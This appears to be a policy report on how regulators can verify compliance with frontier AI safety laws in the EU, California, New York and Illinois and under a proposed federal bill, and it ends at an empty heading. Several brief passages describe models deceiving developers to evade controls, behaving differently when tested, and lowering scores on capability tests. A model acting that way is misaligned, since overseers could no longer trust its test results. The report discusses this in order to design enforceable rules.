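# Enforcing uniform AI safety standards where compliance is hard to observe

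## What a regulator of frontier AI can and cannot see

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer is the company that trains it and puts it into use, which European Union (EU) law calls the "provider". Since 2024, the EU and the American states of California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws to reduce the chance that these models contribute to a disaster, such as a biological attack, a large cyberattack or a developer losing control of its model.

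The laws differ in detail, but all are hard to enforce for the same reason. A rule binds a company only if somebody can discover that the company broke it, and most of what a frontier developer does happens on its own computers, among its own staff. The problem is worse for a uniform standard, meaning one set of binding requirements for every covered developer, because if the authority can check only some developers, the standard in practice binds only those.

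Suppose a developer declares three things to a regulator. First, it spent 100 days in the spring training a new model on 30,000 specialised chips in its own data centre, using a little over 10^26 arithmetic operations. Second, it tested the model for dangerous abilities before release. Third, it followed its safety framework throughout, which is its published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Which of these claims could an outsider confirm?

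The building is easy to detect because it stands in plain view and draws tens of megawatts. An outsider can also estimate how much computation its chips could perform. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second (an invented but realistic figure), 30,000 of them can perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. But this estimate doesn't show how the chips were used. In those 100 days, they could have completed two training runs that each used half that computation, or one run followed by weeks of answering customers' questions. The outsider has only the developer's word about the tests and the framework.

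### From training run to release

A model contains billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets or changes them. It begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on selected examples and applies reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training compute is the total number of operations in both stages, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions or multiplications).

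Besides training the model, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards and decides whether to release it. Its staff may use the model to write code or run experiments long before any customer does, and a developer can keep a model for internal use and never release it.

Scientists tend to define frontier AI by its abilities, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* does. American legislators have instead used a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. California's enacted law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and New York and Illinois have the same clause. Whether the law covers a model can therefore depend on post-training, which is hard for outsiders to observe.

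### What leaves a trace outside the company

Computing hardware is the natural place to start looking, for several reasons given by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Frontier training needs large clusters of hardware, which are hard to hide, and the amount of hardware can be measured. Few companies own enough hardware for such training, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to track because people can easily copy and share them.

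Outside parties can also learn about a developer's hardware without its cooperation. The chipmaker has sales records, the utility has meter readings, the local planning office has a building permit, and anyone with access to satellite imagery can count the cooling units on the data center's roof.

After a model is publicly released, independent researchers can measure its abilities and try to defeat its safeguards. However, they are testing the finished product with its filters switched on. The version the developer tested before deciding to release may have behaved differently, and the researchers may never have had access to it.

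Physical evidence can show a regulator how much computing capacity there is and where it is, but very little about what the chips computed. The Board notes that power meters and network monitors fitted to existing machines could measure energy use and patterns of communication between chips, but could not provide internal information about the computation. A regulator who knew the electricity consumption of every data centre in the country would have a good idea of who could train a frontier model, but not much idea of who had done so carefully.

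Post-training, for example, is hard for a regulator to see because it can run in the same buildings and on the same chips as everything else, in many separate jobs instead of one long one. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to identify, because much of it involves having the model generate answers, which it also does for paying customers.

Customers cannot observe how a developer uses a model internally. The state laws require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, but its assessments of risk from internal use reach the state only as confidential summaries. Outsiders would also not see some of the most serious events. For example, California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. Evidence of this would probably exist only in the developer's logs.

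Developers keep test results on their own servers, so outsiders can't tell how many tests they ran, how hard the testers tried to draw out a dangerous ability, or whether they repeated an alarming test until the result improved. Security practices are even harder to observe. They mostly become visible when they fail, and even then a failure can go unnoticed, because a thief who has copied a model's weights has good reason to keep quiet.

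The Board notes that even developers have difficulty directly verifying many properties of frontier models, because interpretability, the set of techniques for understanding a model's inner workings, is not yet adequate. A regulator with access to all of a developer's files could confirm that the developer ran a certain test and got a certain result, but this would not establish that the model is safe. A rule that requires proof of safety may therefore require something the developer cannot supply.

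Some things that are hard to observe can still be verified. The Board's list of properties that parties could verify today or in the near future includes the amount of compute, its division between training and use, the provenance of training data, and compliance with safety testing protocols. The last two can't be observed from outside, but the Board includes them because it has in mind auditors with some access, audit trails that are difficult to falsify, hardware that attests to its own activity, and employees who can speak without losing their jobs. Each of these needs either the developer's consent or a law that overrides its refusal.

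### False declarations and missing ones

A regulator who receives a declaration has to consider both its correctness (whether what the developer declared is true) and its completeness (whether the developer declared everything it should have). These terms come from nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check states' accounts of their nuclear material. Iraq is the standard example of why both matter: before 1991, inspectors were verifying the material Iraq had declared while Iraq pursued an undeclared enrichment programme.

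In the invented case above, the declaration is incorrect if the run really took 3 × 10^26 operations, or if the model failed a test that the developer reports it passed. It is incomplete if the developer left out another run in a rented data centre abroad, or a more capable model built for its own researchers. Renting capacity abroad is a realistic worry, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists it as a way around checks that depend on the location of hardware.

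Correctness is the easier of the two to check, though not easy. The regulator has a statement, knows who made it, and can ask for the records behind it, such as job logs and raw test output. Forged records still have to agree with one another and with the chips, the calendar and what the staff remember.

To check that a developer's disclosures are complete, the regulator has to look for runs that nobody has told it about. Records that the developer selects are of little help, because a developer that hid a run will leave it out of the records too. The regulator has to start from outside evidence, such as a shipment of chips with no declared destination, a power load that no declared activity explains, or an employee who comes forward. This evidence is crude, but for checking completeness its precision matters less than the fact that the developer doesn't choose what evidence exists.

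A single report can also mislead by omission. A developer could run nine evaluations and describe only the seven with reassuring results, and every sentence in its report would be true. The state laws prohibit materially misleading statements as well as materially false ones, which may catch the worst cases, but they make an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. They also let a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns permit, so a reader can know that something was removed, but nothing in the report shows that an evaluation was never mentioned.

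### Disclosure, monitoring and examination

The easiest way for a regulator to learn what happens inside a company is to require the developer to disclose it, and the state laws rely heavily on such disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a group that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why. Frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so California trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims.

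Having developers disclose information and regulators check it is sensible if the checking happens. Developers have the strongest motive to leave out the facts that the regulator most wants, and a government that relies on disclosure because it lacks expertise is also slow to notice a bad disclosure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

In monitoring, the regulator, or someone acting for it, continuously tracks who buys chips, which sites draw power and which customers rent large clusters, without waiting for the developer's account. Monitoring is the main defence against undeclared runs, but it provides almost no evidence of whether a safety test was honest.

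The Board describes a scheme that combines monitoring with disclosure. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that provide the computing power would verify the notification before granting access. An undeclared training run would then be blocked at the start rather than discovered years later. The scheme suits developers that rent their computing power. A developer that owns its data centres has no separate provider to verify the notification, so the regulator would need another party to do it.

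The remaining option is to send people to look. An audit is an independent examination of whether a developer's claims and practices meet stated criteria. An inspection is an examination of premises, systems or records under a public authority's legal powers. The difference matters most when a developer refuses access, because an auditor can record the refusal but an inspector may have legal means to overcome it. Both can examine test results, security arrangements and post-training logs, which monitoring cannot reach. But skilled examiners are scarce and their work is slow, so they see only a sample, and an audit of a declared training run will not by itself reveal an undeclared one. Much depends on whether one kind of evidence leads to another. For example, a regulator could question a developer about an unexplained power load, then inspect if the answer is evasive.

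### The law in December 2026

Four of the five texts in the table below are law. California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York followed that December with an act that its governor and legislature then rewrote to match California's more closely (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as strong opposition by the Trump administration to state laws of this kind.

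The definitions come from the enacted texts, including the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For the federal proposal, they come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day. In November 2026, Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, described the federal proposals as not yet law.

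| Law | Who is covered | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with a stricter tier for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations; "large" ones had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, affiliates included | 1 January 2026 |
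| New York RAISE Act | The same groups, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same groups | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers above 10^26 operations; "large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months; "very large" means above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Not law; introduced 23 July 2026; frameworks due one year after enactment at the earliest |

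The federal bill and the state laws would classify some companies differently. A young developer with $100 million of revenue and $2 billion of AI spending over three years would count as large under the federal bill but not under any of the state laws.

All four American texts make coverage depend on figures that come from the developer's own records. Revenue is the more public figure, at least for a listed company. Only the developer, and perhaps its cloud provider, can know the operation count. California's legislature noticed this problem and instructed the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, beginning no later than 1 January 2027, and to aim for "definitions that are verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer" (quoted from AGORA's copy).

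## Writing a rule whose breach can be seen

California wants definitions that outsiders can verify, and the same goal applies to the duties in a law. Two rules with the same purpose can differ greatly in how easily anyone could prove that a company broke them, and much of that difference comes from how the rules are drafted.

Suppose a legislature wants to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. An equipment standard would require a particular safeguard, such as storage machines that release the weights only if two employees approve. A performance standard would set a result and let developers choose how to achieve it. For example, it could require that a team of hired attackers fail to extract the weights within a month. A management-based rule would require each developer to write its own security plan and follow it.

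*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes these forms by the stage of a firm's work that they regulate. Management-based rules apply to planning, equipment standards (which the paper calls technology-based) apply to actions, and performance standards apply to results.

Equipment standards are usually the easiest to check, because an inspector only has to look for the device. But they require that device even when a firm could get the same protection more cheaply or something better has come along. Performance standards let each firm choose its cheapest method, but somebody has to measure the result, which is difficult if the harm is rare or takes years to appear. Management-based rules give firms the most freedom and require the least technical knowledge from the legislature. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a firm has the required plan, but judging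 whether the plan is any good can take as much expertise as writing it.

### Two rules for the same oil tankers

Some of the best evidence on which rules firms obey comes from shipping, where governments applied an equipment standard and a performance standard at the same time. Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist at the University of Oregon, studied the results.

Mitchell (1995) explains in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* that after delivering its cargo, a tanker would fill some of its tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out the others with more seawater. The oil still clinging to the tanks was about 0.4 percent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average tanker. Captains pumped the oily water overboard before they reached port because this was the cheapest way to get rid of it. Across the world's fleet, these discharges put a million tons of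 oil or more into the sea each year.

The international convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, set three limits on discharges. Within 50 miles of a coast, and in specially protected areas, a discharge must leave no visible trace of oil on the water. Elsewhere, a tanker may release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole ballast voyage, it may release no more than 1/15,000th of its cargo capacity. For a ship that carries 100,000 tons, that is less than 7 tons, compared with the 400 tons that used to go overboard.

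MARPOL also required equipment. Segregated ballast tanks keep the seawater used as ballast away from the oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

The discharge limits looked like the better policy on cost alone. Mitchell reports that separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage without benefiting the owner economically, while careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil. Full compliance with the discharge limits would also have eliminated almost all oil pollution from tankers. The oil companies supported the limits. Most shipping states opposed the equipment rules and accepted them largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls,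 which would have cost more.

Yet Mitchell (1994) found in *Regime design matters* that the equipment rule produced "dramatically higher levels of compliance". Both rules covered the same countries over the same period, and shipowners had strong economic reasons to cheat on both. He therefore attributes the difference to the design of the rules.

Tanker owners had a reason to break the discharge limits despite the $17,000 saving, probably because they did not always own the oil. An independent owner had the trouble of saving it, but the benefit could go to somebody else. Oil companies were especially keen on the limit for the whole voyage because it forced independent owners to conserve oil that they would otherwise have dumped.

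The discharge limits were also very hard to enforce. To prove that a tanker had left a visible slick near the coast, a patrol had to find the slick and connect it to the ship. Proving that a ship had exceeded 60 litres a mile was harder still, because a pilot who sees a slick can't easily tell how much oil per mile produced it. Even with good evidence, such a case went to the courts of the country where the ship was registered, and countries with large shipping interests had little enthusiasm for regulating shipping.

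Inspectors could detect a breach of the limit for the whole voyage when a tanker arrived to load new cargo, because perfectly clean tanks meant it had almost certainly dumped its oil on the way. But these inspectors worked for oil-exporting states, which had little to gain from delaying their customers' ships.

Illegal discharges continued long after MARPOL. The U.S. General Accounting Office's *Marine Pollution* (2000) reports almost 2,400 confirmed cases involving foreign-registered vessels of all kinds in American coastal waters from 1993 through 1998. The figure includes discharges of garbage and other harmful substances as well as oil. Because it covers only confirmed cases, it can't show how many ships obeyed the rules.

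By contrast, inspectors in any port a ship visits can check whether a ballast tank is missing. MARPOL let them detain a ship without the equipment until it no longer threatened the marine environment. Detention costs the owner money every day, and it doesn't require anyone to win a case in a foreign court.

Most owners never had the chance to operate a tanker without the required tanks. To build one, an owner needed a shipyard willing to leave the tanks out, a certificate from a classification society (a private body that surveys ships against technical standards), and cover from an insurer, which would normally want to see that certificate. Each of these firms would have risked its reputation to save the owner $5 million. The equipment rule was nearly self-enforcing because breaking it required the cooperation of all these firms, whereas an illegal discharge required only the ship's crew.

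### How far the tanker lesson carries

A rule that worked for tankers may not work elsewhere. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, warns that a treaty may succeed because the problem it addressed was easy, and that the problem also influences which rules governments choose. He compares a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer with one on trade in endangered species. The wildlife treaty was much harder to enforce, partly because millions of people could trade in wildlife, while only a limited number of factories made the chemicals.

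By that measure, frontier AI is a promising case for enforcement. There are few developers, and they depend on chipmakers, cloud companies and insurers that could in principle do what shipyards and classification societies did for tankers.

Deciding what equipment to require is difficult. Engineers knew that separate tanks would keep ballast water away from oil, and the tanks did this just by being there. No known device makes a model safe. A law could require tamper-resistant logs or secure storage for weights, and both would be useful, but a model whose weights were perfectly secure could still give a customer dangerous instructions.

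Many safeguards also have to keep working after they are installed. Ballast water treatment systems, which are meant to stop ships from carrying living organisms between oceans, are a cautionary example from shipping. Riviera's *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges* criticizes regulators for judging these systems by their certificates instead of by what the ships discharge. This is a critic's account in the trade press, but the weakness it describes is general. An inspector who finds the right machine on board knows that the owner bought it, but may still know nothing about the water being discharged. A filter that screens a model's answers is more like a treatment system than a ballast tank, because a developer can install it and then switch it off, and users can find ways around it.

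### When the product can recognise the test

A performance standard doesn't require a particular device, so a legislature that doesn't know how to make a model safe can still say what the model must not do. But regulators can't observe everything a product does, so they measure how it behaves in a test and assume it behaves similarly at other times. The carmaker Volkswagen exploited that assumption for years.

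American law limits how much nitrogen oxide, a group of harmful gases, a diesel car may emit. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen installed software, of a kind the law calls a defeat device, that detected these tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency.

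The fraud was discovered by researchers who were not looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure how clean American diesels were in ordinary driving. The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on public roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the roads and instruments had not caused the high readings. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test at the California air regulator's laboratory.

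The engineers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found they still emitted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its diesels for the following year without an explanation. The software was in nearly 500,000 cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

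The laboratory test was more precise than the road measurements because every car drove the same schedule at a controlled temperature. Road measurements vary with hills, traffic and weather, but their great advantage was that the car could not detect that it was being tested. A performance standard is enforceable only if the product cannot distinguish at least some of the measurements from ordinary use.

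Some language models also behave differently when they detect a test, and they can do so without anyone having programmed them to.

The nearest equivalent of a road test is to examine what models do for real users. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) developed a way to check records of this behaviour automatically. The method is aimed at companies that build products on AI models, but it could be useful to anyone who has to compare conduct with a rule. A person writes the rule in a formal logic of time, with terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually". A language model reads the record and marks when relevant events happen, for example that a customer has paid or that a human has authorised a transaction. An ordinary program then works out whether the sequence of events breaks the rule.

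Splitting the work this way helped a great deal. When language models judged the whole record by themselves, their accuracy fell as the relevant events got further apart and as the number of rules grew. With the program handling the logic, even small models found violations as well as leading ones or better. The method still needs access to the records and a rule precise enough to write down.

### Rules that require a plan

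Lawmakers turn to management-based rules when they cannot specify the right device or easily measure the result. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that such rules can be effective when firms differ from one another and results are relatively hard to monitor.

Meat inspection shows how such a rule works. American inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, a method known as "poke and sniff", but people can't see or smell most dangerous microbes. In 1996 the U.S. Department of Agriculture began to require a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each meat and poultry firm has to list what could go wrong at every stage of processing and identify the critical control points, such as cooking, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For each point the firm sets a limit, such as a minimum temperature, and says how often it will check the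 limit and what it will do after a failure. It must also keep extensive records.

The firm chooses the limits, and an inspector can then compare them with the thermometer log. The department can also take its own samples. The department doesn't approve plans in advance, but a firm violates the rule if its plan turns out to be inadequate or if it ships contaminated food, even if it followed the plan.

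Coglianese and Lazer list several potential advantages of this approach. The firm usually knows more about its risks than the government does, so its measures may be cheaper and more effective. Managers are more likely to consider a rule reasonable if they wrote it, so they may be more likely to comply. Firms can also experiment with new methods. But Coglianese and Lazer add that regulators have to get involved at several stages of production, and that it is unclear what counts as good management.

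There is some evidence that requiring plans changes what firms do. In the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturers to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals, without setting emission limits or requiring particular equipment. In 2007 Lori Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those subject to these rules with those that weren't. She looked at the quantity of chemicals they released, their efforts to prevent pollution and the number of chemicals they reported to a national register, and found that the rules had a "measurable positive effect" on environmental performance.

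This is encouraging, and the sample is large, but the result doesn't transfer easily to AI. Plants report their own figures to the national register, so some of the improvement could reflect changes in reporting. More importantly, a plant can weigh its chemical releases, so both Bennear and the managers who made a plan could see whether releases fell. A frontier developer has no comparable measure of the risk that its model will contribute to a catastrophe.

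### Why California chose plans, and the problem of vague ones

California's SB 53 is mainly a management-based rule. A large developer has to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover but lets the developer choose how to handle each one. These subjects include how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased weights.

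In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer's group explains this choice as a response to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for better evidence could expose the public to serious harm. Requiring developers to manage their risks and disclose how they do it gives the state some protection now and more evidence for later laws.

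AI fits half of Coglianese and Lazer's test very well, because the results of safety work are extremely hard to monitor. It is less obvious that AI fits the other half, which requires regulated firms to differ from one another. The few frontier developers train similar models on similar chips, and they differ much less than a slaughterhouse and a fish cannery do. A better argument for flexibility is that the same developer's methods may be quite different in two years.

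The main objection to requiring developers to follow their own frameworks is that they will write vague ones, because every specific promise adds legal risk. Suppose one developer writes that it will test each new model for biological risks before any employee uses it, and will delay the release if the model scores above 20 percent on a named test. Another writes that it will carry out appropriate testing and take proportionate measures. If both release a model that scores 30 percent, only the first has clearly broken its commitment. The rule then punishes the developer that gave the public more information.

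Publication discourages empty frameworks to some extent, because customers, journalists and competitors can see them. But few customers will read one, and the risk of embarrassment constrains a developer less than a legal duty would. SB 53's duty to follow a framework also has no equivalent of the rule against shipping contaminated meat. A developer that fully followed a weak framework would have met that duty even if its model caused harm.

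Legislators can reduce the problem without writing the plans themselves. The meat rules let each firm choose its limits but require it to include them. An AI law could similarly require every developer to specify in its framework which tests it will run, what result would stop a release and who makes the decision. Singer's group treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make as it implements the law. Too much detail would bring back the rigidity the state wanted to avoid, and could help attackers if it covered security. But a law can require a number and still let the developer choose it and later revise it.

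Deadlines matter as much as numbers. Alamdari and colleagues use the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. The company complies whether it pays at once or months later, so an unpaid invoice never proves a breach. A promise to "address" a dangerous ability has the same defect. If the framework commits the developer to fixing the problem before release, or within 30 days, an inspector can identify a breach if the problem remains after that deadline.

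### Four candidate rules for AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) studies how countries could check one another's compliance. Its methods should work for any rule on large-scale AI that drafters can express as measurable properties of models, data and code, which gives them a useful test. The table applies a similar test to four invented rules by asking what evidence would prove that a developer had broken each one.

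| Candidate rule | What would prove a breach | Who could obtain the evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute cap:** no training run above 10^27 operations without a permit | Records of chip use that add up to more than the cap | Partly outsiders, through chip sales, power use and cloud records; the rest is in the developer's logs | Good for a large excess, poor near the limit |
| **Security control:** weights stay on machines that need two people's approval to release them | A machine that releases them on one person's approval | Anyone with access to the machines | Good with access, very poor without it |
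| **Framework duty:** the developer must follow its own published framework | A specific promise, and a record showing that the developer didn't keep it | The developer, its staff and anyone who can demand its records | Good to hopeless, depending on the wording |
| **Capability limit:** no release of a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon | A demonstration that the model gives such help | Testers with the right expertise and access to the model | Good if the demonstration succeeds, but a failed attempt proves little |

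Outside evidence can sometimes clear a developer of breaking the compute cap, an advantage the table doesn't show. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example would need more than two and a half years to perform 10^27 operations. If the developer has no other chips, it can't have broken the cap in its first year, whatever its logs record. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger, so a regulator could enforce the cap perfectly and still miss a dangerous model trained with less computation.

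The security control is the closest to a ballast tank, because an inspector can establish a breach by examining a machine, without judging the company's culture. But a thief may get at the weights some other way, and the developer could disable the control after the inspector leaves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* doesn't claim to cover companies' general cybersecurity, although it suggests that on-chip mechanisms and network taps could help verify some security rules inside a computing cluster.

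The capability limit is closest to what the public wants, and it's the hardest to enforce. After release, one convincing demonstration proves a breach, but the model is already on the market. Before release, a hundred failed attempts may only mean that the testers weren't skilled enough, and even if they succeed, people can still dispute whether the help was "substantial". A legislature could instead ban the release of any model that scores above a fixed mark on a named test. That breach would be easy to prove, but developers would have a reason to train models to do badly on that test, and a model that detected the test could pass by lowering its score, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they detected a test.

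## Making one standard bind across states and countries

Even a rule that inspectors can easily check binds only the developers within its jurisdiction. A frontier developer might have its headquarters in California, its largest data centre in Texas, and customers in every American state and most countries. Several governments may regulate some of its work while none regulates the rest.

The usual argument for a single standard is that it costs less to follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, almost all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI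 Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, and only three states have frontier safety laws like SB 53. A developer can probably publish much the same framework in all three because the laws are so alike, so merging them would save little.

A better argument for uniformity is that it stops developers from avoiding strict rules by moving their work. If one state requires careful testing and its neighbour doesn't, a developer can do its riskiest work in the neighbouring state. State laws partly prevent this by covering models deployed in the state, even if they were trained elsewhere, as New York's law does. But a model that only the developer's own staff use might never enter the state.

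Regulators also learn more when every developer answers the same questions. If California and Illinois defined a safety incident differently, nobody could tell whether a higher count in Illinois reflected more accidents or a wider definition.

The main risk of a single standard is that a mistake in it applies everywhere. Suppose every government uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and developers learn to build dangerous models with a tenth of that. No regulator would then have authority over those models, or experience with a different threshold. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, who argued for local experiment by calling the states "laboratories of democracy" whose results could guide Congress. So far, though, the states have tried little variation, since all three state laws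 use the same threshold and impose similar duties. The most useful difference is that Illinois will require audits from 2028.

### Ceilings, floors and two other routes

In the United States, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can decide how far this preemption extends. Ceiling preemption displaces state laws even when they are stricter than the federal one. Floor preemption sets a national minimum, so it displaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force.

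A government can also recognise another government's rules as equivalent to its own. Both sets of rules remain in force, but a company that obeys the recognised rules is treated as having obeyed both.

The EU can set a common standard more directly, by passing a regulation. A regulation applies in all 27 member states without any national parliament having to act, whereas a directive takes effect through laws that each country writes for itself. The AI Act is a regulation, and it also stops member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows them, so it largely sets both the minimum and the maximum requirements.

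The same law can be enforced differently from place to place. The EU's data protection law is a regulation, like the AI Act, but national authorities enforce it, and critics have long complained that Ireland's authority, which supervises many of the largest American technology companies, is too slow. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose AI models by having only the European Commission enforce the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what they changed afterwards.

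### Attempts to override state laws without Congress

American politicians have tried several of these routes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump responded that December with Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list those it considered "onerous" (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). Under the order, states with such laws could also lose some of their money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

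An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. It can only make the law more expensive for a state to keep, because the state may have to defend it in court and give up federal money.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that described a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Under implied preemption, federal law overrides a state law without Congress expressly saying so if a court concludes that a company could not obey both or that the state law would obstruct a federal purpose.

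The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's argument is stronger, because a policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and doesn't bind the courts. Colorado also replaced its act before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. The case for preemption is even weaker for frontier safety, because state laws have no federal scheme for frontier models to conflict with.

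Political pressure has been more effective. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required large developers in Utah to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate.

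### What Section 9(b) would displace

Only Congress can set one standard for the whole country. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could displace all three state frontier laws. A group of 203 legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against it, warning that technology companies would use the clause in court to strike down state measures.

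The sponsors then split the draft into smaller bills and put its safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) of that bill, as they introduced it in July, would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

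The ban would cover the public safety plan and incident reports in Utah's failed bill, for example. The bill's child protection plan for chatbots would survive under the exception for minors. Whistleblowers' right to sue under the bill would probably survive too, since none of the three areas covers it.

Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Section 9 covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but it has no end date, so by his reasoning it is worse.

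The wording also leaves much for courts to decide. "New" could mean obligations that states adopt after the federal law, in which case California could keep enforcing SB 53. It could also mean obligations beyond those in the federal law. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said in July that the clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, which supports the second reading, but the House text doesn't define the word.

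A second difficulty is that the ban covers disclosing, auditing and reporting, but doesn't clearly cover direct safety requirements. Read literally, it would stop a state from asking a developer to publish its security plan, but let the state require two employees to approve any release of the weights. A court might read it more broadly. If courts don't, the ban would push states away from the flexible rules that developers tend to prefer and towards equipment standards.

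The ban would also cover some developers that are exempt from the main federal duties. Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model, has annual revenue of $600 million, and has spent $700 million on AI over three years. The state laws would count it as large and require a safety framework. The federal bill would not, because its threshold for AI spending is $1 billion, and Section 9(b) would stop the states from enforcing their own requirement. An official in the Commerce Department could raise the bill's revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Each increase would release more developers from the federal framework and audit duties without making them subject to the state laws again.

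The bill would let state attorneys general choose to receive developers' reports and bring cases under the federal law. This is a sensible way to keep several enforcers under one set of rules, if the federal rules cover the right companies.

### Turning the ceiling into a floor

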